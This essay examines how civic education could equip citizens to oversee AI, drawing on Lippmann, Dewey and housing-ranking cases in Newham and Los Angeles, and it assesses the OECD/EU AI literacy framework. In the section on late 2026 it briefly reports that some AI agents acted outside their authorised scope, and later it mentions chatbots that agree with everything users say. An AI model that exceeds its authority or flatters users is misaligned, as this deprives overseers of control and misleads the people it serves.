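# Civic education and the public's capacity to oversee advanced AI

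## What it means for the public to oversee AI

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of citizens, directly or through institutions, to learn what AI systems and their makers do, judge it, and have it changed. AI is, roughly, software that does work that used to need human judgment, such as ranking applicants, reading medical scans or writing text. Some recent systems, known as agents, also carry out long tasks with little supervision. Civic education prepares people, in school and afterwards, to take part in governing themselves. Democratic theorists have long asked how much of it the public needs to control powerful experts. AI makes this question more pressing because a few companies build the strongest systems, and those systems have begun to outdo the specialists citizens usually rely on.

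Research on accountability uses similar definitions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls an agent accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which twenty-five elected barons monitored whether the king kept his promises. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and the demand was backed by military force. On this account, an agent that the forum cannot sanction is not accountable. Kun's examples of forums include voters at an election and a group that audits a company and publishes what it finds, so a forum need not be a court or a regulator. Kun also adds a step after the sanction, an update to the system itself, because the purpose of punishment is to improve later conduct.

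Public oversight differs from a developer's technical oversight of its own models. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) tests a model before release, monitors its use, and can retrain it or switch it off. Organisations that use AI have similar duties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity by people who monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. In its medical examples, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, a designer notices that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. These people have assigned roles, and they succeed if harm becomes less frequent and less severe.

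The public must first decide what counts as harm and who may run the risk of it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that trade-offs between values need democratic legitimation, which no technical system can supply, however capable. It also suggests that AI truly aligned to the public good would need less oversight. That may be true, but people would still have to decide what the public good is, for example when two families need the same flat, and check whether the system serves it.

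### Four roles around one housing list

Suppose a city has far more housing applicants than homes and adopts an AI system to rank them. London had 341,421 households on waiting lists for social housing in 2025, according to the London Assembly's *Barriers at every turn* (2026). One London borough, Newham, has already built a prototype for temporary accommodation, called Domus, which Jessel describes in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*. Officers currently spend about three hours per property searching spreadsheets for the 20 households that fit best, based on number of bedrooms, medical needs, children's special educational needs and ability to top up the rent. Domus removes names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, then lists 20 households with a percentage match for each, all in about three seconds.

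**The user** is the housing officer who opens that list. The officer needs to know what the percentage measures, which facts the software doesn't have, and when to depart from the ranking. Newham's head of AI told Jessel that the prototype was 89.2% accurate and the spreadsheet method less than 60%. Both figures come from the council, and the article doesn't define a correct match. If "correct" means the household an experienced officer would have picked, the tool may have learned the officers' habits along with their skill.

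Users can override an AI system one case at a time, but they can easily lose this power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who sees three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves its freezes on customers' accounts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes such approvals likely. The book uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which the reviewer absorbs the blame without the authority or information to prevent the failure. It argues that responsibility stays with the organisation, though no court has yet divided it between an agent's owner and an agent's reviewer. By contrast, Newham Council says in its public statement that trained officers make or review every decision affecting residents' rights or access to services, and that they "remain fully accountable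 for outcomes". These officers have good reason to ask how much time they get for each review.

**The person affected** is the applicant, who has to know that a ranking exists, what went into it and how to get a mistake corrected. Applicants may learn little of this, as happened in Los Angeles. For years its housing agency relied on a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, that scored people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. It used no machine learning, but it did the same job as the AI in the imagined city. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) follows Chantel Jones, a shelter resident who scored too low for a home. She kept asking her case manager why, but he did not know. An information packet told staff not to volunteer the score or the scoring process. Jones later retook the survey with a case manager she trusted more, said more about her drinking and mental health, and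 scored higher. About a year later, she moved into a studio apartment.

Jones's case also shows that an applicant in this role can correct the record or ask for a new assessment, if she knows there is something to reassess. But *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that Los Angeles withholds some information to protect clients, manage their expectations and stop them gaming the system. The last worry has some basis. A staff member who matched people to homes told The Markup that certain case managers were notorious for giving everybody on their caseload a 17.

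A single applicant also sees only one result, which is poor evidence of a pattern, but pooling the complaints of ten applicants who each suspect a mistake may reveal one. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that members of the public need ways to raise problems collectively after a system goes into use, because its operators cannot fully understand its behaviour without their reports.

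**The voter or campaigner** can reach the people in charge, but needs published information to do so, which some cities provide. New York City's *LL35* (2026), a yearly report on the algorithmic tools that city agencies use, lists 19 agencies with such tools in 2025, up from 11 in 2022. In Los Angeles the information came out only because journalists at The Markup filed public records requests. They obtained more than 130,000 surveys and found that White people received high-need scores more often than Black people, year after year. Among adults under 25 in 2021, 67% of White respondents scored high enough for the top priority group, compared with 56% of Latino and 46% of Black respondents. A gap in scores does not necessarily mean a gap in housing, and the agency's own 2018 report found Black people slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes. But the agency's figures could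 include people who had found a home by themselves, so they could not show how much the score determined who got housed.

The story, which the Los Angeles Times (2023) also ran, prompted the city council to vote unanimously for a motion directing the agency to produce a reform plan by April 2023. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reports that the agency still had not delivered one ten months after the deadline. It had, however, stopped working down from the highest scores and made anyone who scored 8 or higher eligible for priority. This is an example of public oversight, and it shows how slow and partial such oversight can be.

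A campaigner needs some arithmetic as well, because a ranking can produce unequal results without any prejudice in the software. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, work this out for a strict ranking. Officials or an algorithm sort applicants into categories by need, and homes go to the first category, then the second, until they run out. Everyone above the cutoff category gets a home. Inside it, each person's chance is

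(homes − people in higher categories) ÷ people in the cutoff category,

and everyone below it gets nothing. Now take an invented city with 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. The high-need category holds 20 people, 15 from A and 5 from B; the other 80 applicants share the lower category. Within a category everyone has the same chance.

| Homes available | Group A housed | Group B housed | Gap in points | A's rate ÷ B's rate |
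|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65% | 55% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 15% | 5% | 10 | 3 |

Every row of the table uses the same rule and the same people. Only the number of homes changes, yet members of group A go from being slightly more likely to get a home to being three times as likely. The first and last rows have the same gap in percentage points, so a mayor and a protester could both quote true figures about that city and seem to contradict each other. Removing ethnicity from the data, as Newham does, would not change any number in the table. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the relative gap can grow without limit as resources become scarce. Their model is deliberately simple and is not a measurement of any actual city, but it shows how a shortage of homes can widen the relative gap. A check of the software would miss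 this because the number of homes is not in the code. Voters can change that number by electing people who will build.

**The juror, official or elected representative** can write the rule or refuse to buy the system. Domus needs approval from Newham's full council before any wider use. In 2022, according to a City of Toronto report, Toronto's council directed staff to allocate affordable rental homes using a mix of random draw and credit for time spent waiting. No AI is involved, but an AI system could have applied the rule just as well, and elected representatives would still have chosen it.

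People in this role mostly need to understand the trade-off within the rule. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers who shape housing priorities in Los Angeles and showed them two possible AI policies. One equalised the rate at which racial groups received housing, and the other equalised the rate at which they successfully left homelessness. Earlier research had found it very unlikely that a single policy could do both. The policymakers welcomed the idea of an AI matching tool if humans stayed involved in the decisions, but they disagreed on its design. A citizen juror would face the same choice between policies. Jurors would serve in a mini-public, a group that organisers select by lot and give time and evidence to deliberate on a public question. Such groups usually advise, so a juror's power depends on whether officials have promised to listen.

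Some rankings are made for private landlords rather than councils. The University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026) reports that 57 rental technology products were operating in Australia in early 2025 and were increasingly used to vet and score would-be tenants. A rejected applicant cannot vote out a private landlord, so they have to go through a legislature or a regulator.

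### Three kinds of understanding

People who say that citizens should "understand AI" may mean that they should know how the systems work, what the systems do in the world, or who controls and is accountable for them. AI literacy, the knowledge, skills and attitudes needed to understand, use and evaluate AI systems, can include any combination of these. In practice, the three kinds of knowledge do not always go together, as Los Angeles illustrates.

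The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire used to prioritize homeless people for housing, is scored by simple addition. But knowing exactly how it works did not reveal the racial gap in its results, which appeared only when somebody counted them across thousands of people. A ranking tool is also rarely the whole process, and reading its code doesn't show what staff do outside it. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), on the scoring tool of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, notes that staff must still maintain the waiting list and locate the clients on it, which influences when people are referred to a home.

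Control of the VI-SPDAT was harder to trace than either. Two consulting groups wrote the survey, a network of nonprofits administered it, a joint city and county agency chose to rely on it, and federal rules required some system of priorities in exchange for funding. A campaigner might reasonably have started with the consulting groups, but the agency was still using the survey in 2023, three years after one of them announced that it would phase out its support.

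The first kind of understanding is much harder to get with modern AI because, as Kun observes, the inner workings of many systems are opaque even to professionals. Citizens who could not build a system can still count its outcomes and read its contracts, but only if somebody publishes them. In *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, Giovanola (2026) warns of two dangers: institutions may keep formal authority while substantive control passes to the companies that supply their AI, and citizens may keep their rights but lose the practical capacity to use them. Education bears on the second danger, but it can do little about the first unless it teaches people who has gained control.

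### Why the question presses in late 2026

As of October 2026, AI systems match or beat human specialists on many tests, though this does not show that they can do the specialists' jobs or are reliable at everything. In the summer of 2026, developers also disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Both facts weaken checks that citizens have relied on. Outsiders can check a housing list with a spreadsheet, and when laypeople cannot check something themselves, they have generally asked a specialist who can. Specialists are less help when they cannot follow the work either. And if an agent can surprise its own developer, the developer's account of what the agent does is only as reliable as the developer's monitoring.

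There are five main views of how education should prepare the public to oversee AI. The most demanding is that every citizen should learn enough to judge AI for themselves, because they cannot govern it otherwise. Sceptics answer that most people never will, since a single vote is too unlikely to matter to justify the effort of study. Others would teach people to recognise which experts deserve trust, and leave the subject to those experts. Advocates of mini-publics would concentrate on a small, randomly chosen group, who would study the subject properly and deliberate on behalf of everyone else. The newest proposal is to have AI do the teaching, which would be cheap and patient, but citizens would then be learning about AI from the technology they are meant to oversee.

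Much of the disagreement is about facts. It is uncertain whether lessons change what people do or only what they can repeat in a test. A better grasp of probability might improve public judgment, or it might only make people better at defending what they already believe. Schools take years to revise a curriculum, while AI systems change within months. The hardest question is what a layperson can still check once a system is more capable than the experts.

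## The case for educating every citizen

The view that every citizen should learn enough to judge AI rests on an older claim that people who govern themselves must understand what they are governing. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that nobody could meet this standard and that schools were wrong to aim at it. The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's evidence but drew the opposite conclusion about ordinary people's role in government.

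### Lippmann's objection

In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) attacks the ideal of the "omnicompetent" citizen, who knows what is going on and has an opinion worth hearing on every question facing a self-governing community. He begins by saying that although public business was his main interest and he spent most of his time watching it, he could not find the time to do what democratic theory expected of him. He had also met nobody who could, from presidents to professors of political science.

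The argument is roughly that citizens have to earn a living and raise children, which leaves them too little time to follow all public affairs. While they watch one issue, many others change. Lippmann read a five-hundred-page civics textbook that covered twelve city problems in eleven pages. He complained that it gave no rule for deciding whether his duty on Thursday was to think about the Brooklyn subways or the Manchurian Railway. On this argument, publishing more facts would not help much, because more are already in print than anyone wants to read. The railroads published their accounts, for example, but only a few bankers, shippers and regulators read them. Good character is no substitute for knowledge either, since a person with excellent principles can still be wrong about the facts.

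Lippmann argued that schools cannot close the gap because problems appear and change faster than teachers can understand them, let alone teach them to children. A pupil who had mastered the American problems of 1925 would not be equipped for those of 1935. With AI, that ten-year interval is more like months.

Lippmann thinks that even a citizen who somehow did keep up would still be an outsider. Insiders make the particular decisions and know the circumstances, while outsiders can only say yes or no to what insiders propose or have done. He insists that this difference comes from position and has little to do with talent, which is why excellent scientists and car manufacturers often talk nonsense about politics. His distinction fits AI rather well, since the engineer who wrote a housing algorithm and the housing officer are each outsiders in the other's workplace.

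Lippmann also cites voting figures. In Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, only 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted, and about a quarter of the abstainers whom researchers interviewed said they were not interested. Turnout at presidential elections fell from 80.75% in 1896 to 52.36% in 1920, although reformers had given voters more to vote on. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The eligible population trebled between 1896 and 1920, and 1920 was the first presidential election after the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women nationally, so the two percentages describe different electorates. Low turnout also shows only that people did not vote, and they might have learned plenty if they had seen a reason to. But the argument about time does not depend on these figures, and economists later made it more precise with the idea of rational ignorance.

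### What Lippmann left for the public to do

Lippmann wanted to keep elections but have the public do less, and do it better. He compared the public to a theatergoer who arrives in the middle of the third act, decides who seems to be the hero, and leaves before the end. Because the public cannot judge the merits of most disputes, he argued, it needs signs that an uninformed person can read.

Lippmann most trusted the test of inquiry, which asks which party is least willing to submit its claim to investigation and accept the result. For a proposed new rule, he asked whether it says how people will settle disputes about its meaning, whether they can amend it by consent, and whether they must give due notice first. For a rule already in force, he took widespread protest or disobedience as a sign that something is wrong, though the public usually cannot tell what. Where no such test applies,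 he advised the public to stay neutral.

An imaginary dispute in Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) shows how this would work. Judge Gary, speaking for a steel company, says its workers are well paid. Mr Foster, speaking for the workers, says they are exploited. A neutral chairman compares wages with the cost of living and finds that two groups of workers earn less than the official minimum living wage. Gary answers that higher wages would ruin the company, but he will not open his books because they are private. The chairman tells the public that the wages are too low and that the company declines to raise them for reasons it refuses to state. A newspaper reader who knows nothing about steel can form a sensible opinion from that. If an AI developer said its model was safe but refused to let outsiders test it, the same reader could form a sensible opinion without knowing anything about neural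 networks.

Lippmann admits that the test reveals nothing if every party accepts inquiry, and that sincerity does not prove intelligence. A company that understood the test might also agree to an inquiry whose terms it had written.

The chairman in the story also needs someone to compile the wage tables. Lippmann proposed a research bureau for each federal department, with secure funding, lifetime tenure for its staff, and a right to examine all papers and question any official. The reports would go mainly to legislators and administrators. He thought private citizens could not digest the reports themselves, though they might belong to societies that paid someone to study them.

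This leaves schools with a smaller job. Lippmann thought they had been turning out "amateur executives", people with a smattering of what an official needs to know. He wanted schools to separate education for citizenship from education for office, and to train the public in tests such as the ones above. *Public Opinion* adds practical exercises. Pupils would check where a reporter filed a newspaper story, the authority for each statement, and whether the reporter had seen the event. They would also learn to notice their own stereotypes.

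A Lippmann-style lesson on AI could have students question a developer's safety announcement. They would ask who ran the test, who paid for it, whether anybody outside the company could repeat it, and what happens if a user objects to the result. The lesson would cover almost nothing about how the model works, so it would not go out of date when the model did. Lippmann partly supports the case for universal civic education, because he thought everyone could learn something useful, though much less than the textbooks promised.

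### Dewey's reply

Dewey argues in *Democracy and Education* (1916) that democracy is first of all a way of living together, in which people share their experience and take account of one another in what they do. Elections and parliaments serve this way of life. In *Search for the Great Community*, a chapter of his later book on the public, he adds that democracy has to reach the family, the school, industry and religion as well as the state. On this view, a school is already part of democratic life, and pupils learn to inquire together by doing it.

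In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) defines a public as the people who are indirectly affected by what others do and so share an interest in controlling the consequences. An arrangement between two people is private if its effects stop with them. But when merchants plan to monopolise a market, their conversation affects many people who took no part in it, and those people form a public. A public need not be the same group as the electorate. For example, when a city buys an algorithm to rank applicants for housing, the applicants belong to the public it affects, though none of them signed the contract with the supplier.

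Dewey conceded a great deal to Lippmann. In a footnote, he acknowledged a debt to two of Lippmann's books for ideas throughout his discussion, even where his conclusions differed. He doubted that one voter in a thousand read the tariff schedules, and thought that those who did would not be much wiser. He asked how many voters had the competence or time to decide what to do with the plant at Muscle Shoals, which the government had built to make nitrogen for fertiliser and munitions. The decision involved science, farming, industry and finance. He thought modern industry had produced so many overlapping publics that they could hardly recognise themselves. He also said that the kind of knowledge a democratic public would need did not yet exist.

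Dewey argued against leaving decisions to insiders. Expertise is easiest to acquire in technical matters, he wrote, and a technical answer is useful only if somebody has already chosen a sensible policy. He also thought that experts who become a separate class lose contact with the needs they are meant to serve, which makes their knowledge worse. The wearer of a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. For Dewey, voting is valuable partly because people must first discuss issues and persuade one another, which brings such troubles to light.

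Dewey therefore divided the work between experts, who investigate and publish the facts, and citizens, who judge what those facts mean for their common life. Citizens need not be able to investigate for themselves. Dewey thought that critics exaggerated how much intelligence such judgment takes, because they had only observed people who lacked the facts. He also pointed out that people think with the ideas and tools their society gives them, so an ordinary mechanic of the 1920s could talk about ohms and amperes when Isaac Newton could not.

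Dewey's hope is reasonable, and the mechanic is an encouraging example, but perhaps a misleading one. A mechanic works with electricity every day, and if he misunderstands it, the machine does not start. A voter with a mistaken idea about an algorithm may never discover the mistake, so the example does not show that voters would learn as well.

In 2008 the sociologist Michael Schudson argued that scholars writing in the 1980s and 1990s had largely constructed the "Lippmann–Dewey debate" and turned Lippmann into an enemy of democracy. On Schudson's reading, Lippmann wanted experts to inform elected representatives, not to replace them. The original texts support this reading. Lippmann wanted his bureaus to take no part in decisions, and Dewey's footnote does not read like a comment on an opponent of self-government.

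Even without the exaggeration, Lippmann and Dewey disagree about what citizens should do. Lippmann wanted them to watch disputes between insiders, check whether the insiders are following a fair procedure, and support one side. Dewey wanted citizens to help define the problem, preferably by talking with neighbours, because he thought published facts became real public opinion only when people discussed them. Lippmann would have seen this as asking bystanders to do the insiders' work.

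A school following Dewey would start with an AI system that affects its own pupils. Suppose the school uses software to predict who will drop out. The pupils could find out whom it flags, ask the head teacher what it records, compare the answers with what they know about their classmates' lives, and argue about whether the school should keep it. They would need some technical help. They would also learn which questions about the software nobody at the school could answer.

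Publics in Dewey's sense do sometimes form. Shuffelton, in the journal *Education and Culture*, describes the 2012 Chicago teachers' strike as a brief example. Mayor Rahm Emanuel had decided to lengthen the school day and year without a proportional rise in teachers' pay. Parents as well as teachers supported the strike, and much of that support came from how they saw the politicians and their "expert" advisers. It probably helped that every family could see how long the school day was.

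### What a democracy owes each child

Dewey leaves open who should decide what schools teach, and how much of it each child must receive. The political theorist Amy Gutmann took up both questions in *Democratic Education* (1987). Her central idea, conscious social reproduction, is that citizens should decide together, and knowingly, how to educate future citizens. Parents, teachers and the state share this authority.

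A majority could abuse its power over education by raising children unable to question it. Gutmann therefore adds two limits. Under non-repression, neither the state nor any group within it may use education to stifle rational deliberation about different ideas of a good life and a good society. Under non-discrimination, schools may not deny any educable child an education adequate for taking part in politics. Gutmann also sets a minimum, the democratic threshold, which allows some children to receive more schooling than others only if the inequality leaves no child unable to participate effectively in the democratic process.

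These principles apply fairly directly to lessons about AI. A course that kept either the objections to AI or its benefits from pupils would violate non-repression. A course written by a developer would raise a further problem even if every sentence in it were true, because the company would have chosen what future citizens learn about the company. The threshold would let some pupils take advanced courses in machine learning, provided that all the others learned enough to contest a decision or follow a public argument about AI. That level is hard to specify. The principle does not set it, and it presumably rises as governments hand more decisions to software.

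Danielle Allen, also a political theorist, gives a more practical account of what the minimum might contain. In *Education and Equality* (2016) she argues that schools should aim for participatory readiness, the capacity to take part effectively in civic and political life, as well as preparation for work. One component is verbal empowerment, the ability to interpret what others say and to make one's own case. People also need to know how to build relationships and associations, including with people unlike themselves, and to understand the tactics for getting something changed.

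The tactical part would have mattered most to Chantel Jones, the Los Angeles shelter resident who scored too low for a home. An explanation of the questionnaire's arithmetic would have helped her less than knowing that she could retake it, who could arrange that, and where to find other people with the same complaint. Allen's approach would have pupils practise reading a procurement contract, writing an objection, and finding out which committee approves the purchase. But a citizen who is ready to participate may have no process to take part in, as when a private landlord's software rejects her. Readiness then has to include the much longer work of getting a law passed.

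### From spotting deception to acting together

Boyte and Ström (2020) explicitly connect Dewey's tradition with AI in *Agency in an AI Avalanche*. Their account of the technology is dated (they quote an estimate that human-level AI was at least fifty years away), but their argument about schools does not depend on it. They compare three approaches to civic education. Civics teaches how government works. An ethical approach tries to form values through community service and structured discussion. In public work, the approach they favour most, people with different views solve a common problem or make something of public use. The aim is civic agency, the ability to organise across differences and change things.

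Boyte and Ström see a use for all three, but think that information is a poor defence when taught on its own. To help pupils deal with deepfakes, the fabricated video and audio that AI makes easy to produce, they support lessons on checking sources and on why people believe what they want to be true or what confirms their existing opinions. But they worry that a young person who faces all this deception alone may end up feeling more isolated and powerless, so they want schools to teach collective action as well. The worry is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology and needs ordinary psychological evidence to support it.

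Boyte and Ström also object when schools adopt AI without discussing its purpose. One example is DreamBox, a mathematics program that processed up to fifty thousand data points per pupil per hour to personalise lessons. Teachers can use such data well, but whoever builds a program to raise measured performance has already decided what the lessons are for, and they think communities should decide that for themselves. They cite the citizenship schools of the American civil rights movement, where Boyte taught as a young man, as a precedent for the kind of teaching they want. Hundreds of these grassroots schools across the South taught people to work with each other, and with opponents, against segregation.

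*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) draws on Dewey, Boyte and Allen and stresses that people act as citizens from within particular roles. After a fight at school, for example, a pupil asks what to do, a teacher asks how to document it, and a principal asks which penalties the district's policy permits. The paper argues that an AI system can answer all three fluently and still blur who is responsible for what. If this is right, lessons about AI should cover both the system and the responsibilities of the people around it, so that pupils can tell when a chatbot's advice overlooks somebody's duty.

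### When the wearer cannot feel the pinch

This tradition relies heavily on the shoe argument. Excluding ordinary people from decisions about AI would be unfair in any case, but if they know things that experts do not, excluding them also makes the decisions worse. This leaves the question of how far the argument extends.

Public oversight works well when people can feel a harm and see where it comes from. Suppose a housing allocation tool offers a wheelchair user a flat and reports a 92% match, but when she visits, the bathroom door is too narrow. Within a minute she knows something that is missing from the data and that the tool's engineer could not have guessed, though the engineer may still be the right person to correct the tool.

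The saying about the shoe makes it easy to overlook the difference between knowing that something is wrong and knowing what is causing it. With a shoe, the cause is obvious. A rejected applicant knows that she has no home, but she may not know that software ranked her, or that she would have been housed under a different ranking. Dewey wrote that many consequences of modern industry are "felt rather than perceived", because the people who suffer them cannot trace them to their origins. He gives the example of American farmers who expanded on borrowed money while the First World War kept prices high, and then faced a restricted market, higher costs and their mortgages. They felt the effects, but they could not have planned for forces that they hardly knew existed.

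Statistical harm is harder still, because the individual may have nothing to trace. In the Los Angeles scores for under-25s, 67% of White and 46% of Black respondents reached the top priority group. This means 54 of every 100 Black respondents missed it, but only 33 would have if they had scored high as often as White respondents. Nobody can say which of the 54 are the additional 21, so even a respondent who could describe her interview in complete detail could not tell whether she was one of them. The gap alone does not prove that the questionnaire was at fault, since the groups' needs might have differed.

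Users also know less about how a system affects them when the effects are delayed. A child whom a learning program steers towards easier exercises may notice the effect only years later, when she lacks the mathematics for a course she wants to take. By then she has had many teachers and used many programs, so it is hard to tell which was responsible. Users may also like a system that harms them. If a chatbot agrees with everything its user says, the user may report that it is excellent. Such reports are misleading, and collecting more of them would make things worse.

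Dewey's defenders can answer that he never expected the people affected to manage alone. "There can be no public without full publicity", he wrote, meaning publicity about all the consequences that concern people, including those that only systematic inquiry can find. Experts trace and publish the hidden consequences, and those affected can then recognise them as their own. This is more or less what happened in Los Angeles, where The Markup's count revealed a pattern that no applicant could have felt and gave the city council something to vote on.

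The people affected could then help again. The count showed a gap but not its cause. Jones could explain at least her own low score, because she had been more open with a case manager she trusted. A statistician looking only at the totals would not have known to ask about trust. I think the best version of Dewey's argument is that inquiry can reveal a problem nobody noticed, and the people affected can still help to locate it.

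The weakness of this reply is that when a harm is hidden, the public depends on whoever can get the records. Dewey therefore ends up needing something like Lippmann's bureaus, with their right to examine papers and question officials. The Markup could file public records requests because the housing agency was a public body. Such requests usually don't cover a private landlord's scoring software, so pupils who have learned to ask good questions about it may still get no answer. Laypeople also have to be able to understand published findings, and until they can, they must take much on trust. Dewey called science a highly specialised language, harder to learn than any natural one, and hoped that better teaching might someday let laypeople follow it without being able to speak it.

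Publicity helps least with harms that have not happened yet. Dewey's public forms around consequences, and an AI system still in the laboratory may have had none outside it. Lippmann's public responds no earlier, since he observed that public opinion does not challenge even absolute and unaccountable power as long as it provokes no crisis. For most harms, a late response is better than none, and people can correct the system after the first complaints. But if the first failure could be very large or irreversible, they would have to act on tests and forecasts before anyone had felt the harm. A Deweyan can demand that developers publish these, but the citizens who read them would be judging an expert's prediction, and their own experience would not tell them whether to believe it.

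## What schools should teach about AI: skilled use or civic control

Lippmann and Dewey would have set pupils different work, and people who write AI curricula today face a similar choice. A school can teach pupils to use AI well, which means choosing a suitable tool, checking its answers and protecting their own data. It can also teach them to control AI as citizens, by finding out who runs a system, what it does to people and how to get it changed. Most curricula contain some of both, but pupils are much more likely to get lessons on use.

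### The AI Literacy Framework

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, launched a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) binds nobody, but some schools and ministries will probably build on it. It contains 19 competences, or things a pupil should be able to do, in four domains:

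- **Engage with AI** (seven competences) is about recognising AI, understanding roughly how it works and judging its effects.
- **Create with AI** (four) covers making things with AI while keeping one's own ideas in charge.
- **Manage AI** (four) covers dividing work between people and AI.
- **Shape AI** (four) is about how people design, test and improve AI systems.

Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, each with a classroom scenario. For the competence of deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output, pupils at the basic level compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with their teacher's method. At the intermediate level, they plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check the restaurants that an AI tool recommends. At the advanced level, they compare several AI-written accounts of a historical event with reliable sources and argue for the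 one they would put in a report. The levels don't correspond to ages, because pupils start with different amounts of experience.

The framework changed somewhat after its review draft, the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025). That draft had 22 competences, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, and its fourth domain was "designing AI". Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The final version describes pupils' progress in more detail and gives more attention to well-being and self-regulation. It also encourages pupils to see that declining to use AI can be a responsible choice. That choice gives pupils some control over their own use of AI, but it does not let an applicant on a housing list refuse to be ranked by software.

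Educators made up 41% of respondents to the consultation's feedback survey, while young people and parents each made up 6% or less, according to the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026, German edition).

### Which competences concern governing AI?

Going by their titles, about half of the 19 competences are about using AI, and the rest are about judging or changing AI systems. The sorting below is rough because some competences belong partly in both columns.

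| Domain | Mainly about using AI | Mainly about judging or changing AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Decide whether to accept an output | Recognise AI's influence; describe how it works; examine its recommendations; compare its energy use; explain bias; weigh a system against ethical principles |
| Create | Explore ideas; build prototypes; get feedback; respect authenticity and intellectual property | None |
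| Manage | Decide whether to use AI; choose an approach; divide up a task; monitor the work | None |
| Shape | None | Investigate a system's purpose and limits; evaluate it; design one; improve one |

That makes nine competences on the left and ten on the right. But judging a system is only part of governing it. A pupil who can explain why a face recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups has learned something important, but she may still not know who bought the system for her local police or how to object.

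The framework's advanced level comes closest to teaching pupils how to govern AI. Pupils look at how companies and institutions may build AI to serve their own interests, and consider whether social media recommendations affect how people vote. They also research how data centres affect different communities and identify policies that would help. In one scenario under Manage, pupils debate whether AI should have any part in tasks such as allocating resources. A council faces the same question before it buys a system like Domus, the housing tool in Newham.

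The AILit Framework explicitly mentions regulation in one of its knowledge statements, which is that people should understand, audit and regulate AI systems. In the interactive version, this statement belongs to only one of the 19 competences, improving AI systems for human well-being. In the advanced scenario for that competence, teams design or modify a model that warns people with asthma about local health risks. This is a good project, but the pupils work as engineers and don't audit or regulate AI systems.

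The other 57 scenarios, three for each competence, have the same gap. Pupils never ask a company or a public body to disclose or change something. In the most outwardly civic scenario, teams use AI to write messages for a public awareness campaign about a local issue such as food waste, not about AI itself.

The civic material's place in the framework also matters. The OECD and European Union accept that teachers cannot cover everything in equal depth, and encourage them to choose what suits their pupils. They also expect that Shape may need extra time and support. Both points are realistic, but together they mean that a pupil could complete a full course of AI lessons, taught as the framework suggests, without learning how anyone holds an AI system to account.

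Some of the technical content may also prepare pupils badly to oversee advanced AI. According to another knowledge statement, AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality" even though it simulates them. This is a useful warning for a child who thinks a chatbot is her friend, but it might also lead a pupil to conclude that AI cannot outdo a specialist because it lacks critical thinking. Citizens deciding how much oversight an AI system needs have to know what it can do, even if philosophers dispute whether it really reasons.

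### What PISA will test in 2029

PISA, the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment, compares how 15-year-olds perform across countries. In 2029 it will test media and AI literacy for the first time. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the assessment, which may change after a pilot study and a field trial.

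The draft lists five competences. Pupils should be able to find and use digital content and AI tools, analyse and evaluate what they find, take part and collaborate online, and create content. The fifth, reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly, applies to all the others. The expert group recommends spending a quarter of the testing time on analysis and evaluation, a quarter on creation, and half on the other three.

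Some questions will be short. A pupil might see several images and have to decide which are advertisements, or which came from an AI system, and explain why. Other tasks will take place in a simulated digital environment with tools such as a browser, a chat program and an AI system, because what pupils say they would do may differ from what they do when they have a real choice of tools.

In the worked example, the pupil plays a journalist. Her manager sends her a link to a trending news story and asks her to verify it before the newspaper decides whether to publish. She opens the story, types her own keywords into a search engine, and reads some of the results in separate tabs. The search will probably run on a simulated web. Ideally, she also looks up who wrote each page and whether the source is credible, a technique known as lateral reading. She then reports that the story is accurate,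 partly accurate or inaccurate, and supplies at least one source containing the information she based her decision on. If she is unsure, she can ask for more time. Afterwards she might use a simulated AI system to make a picture for a social media post.

Lippmann would have approved of most of this, since it resembles the newspaper exercises in *Public Opinion*, which the draft cites. The task is also better than asking pupils to recite the definition of a reliable source. But the test designers have put the necessary evidence on the simulated web, where a pupil who opens enough tabs can find it. With a private landlord's scoring software or an AI developer's unpublished tests, the evidence may not be public. A citizen then has to know how to demand it, or what to conclude from a refusal.

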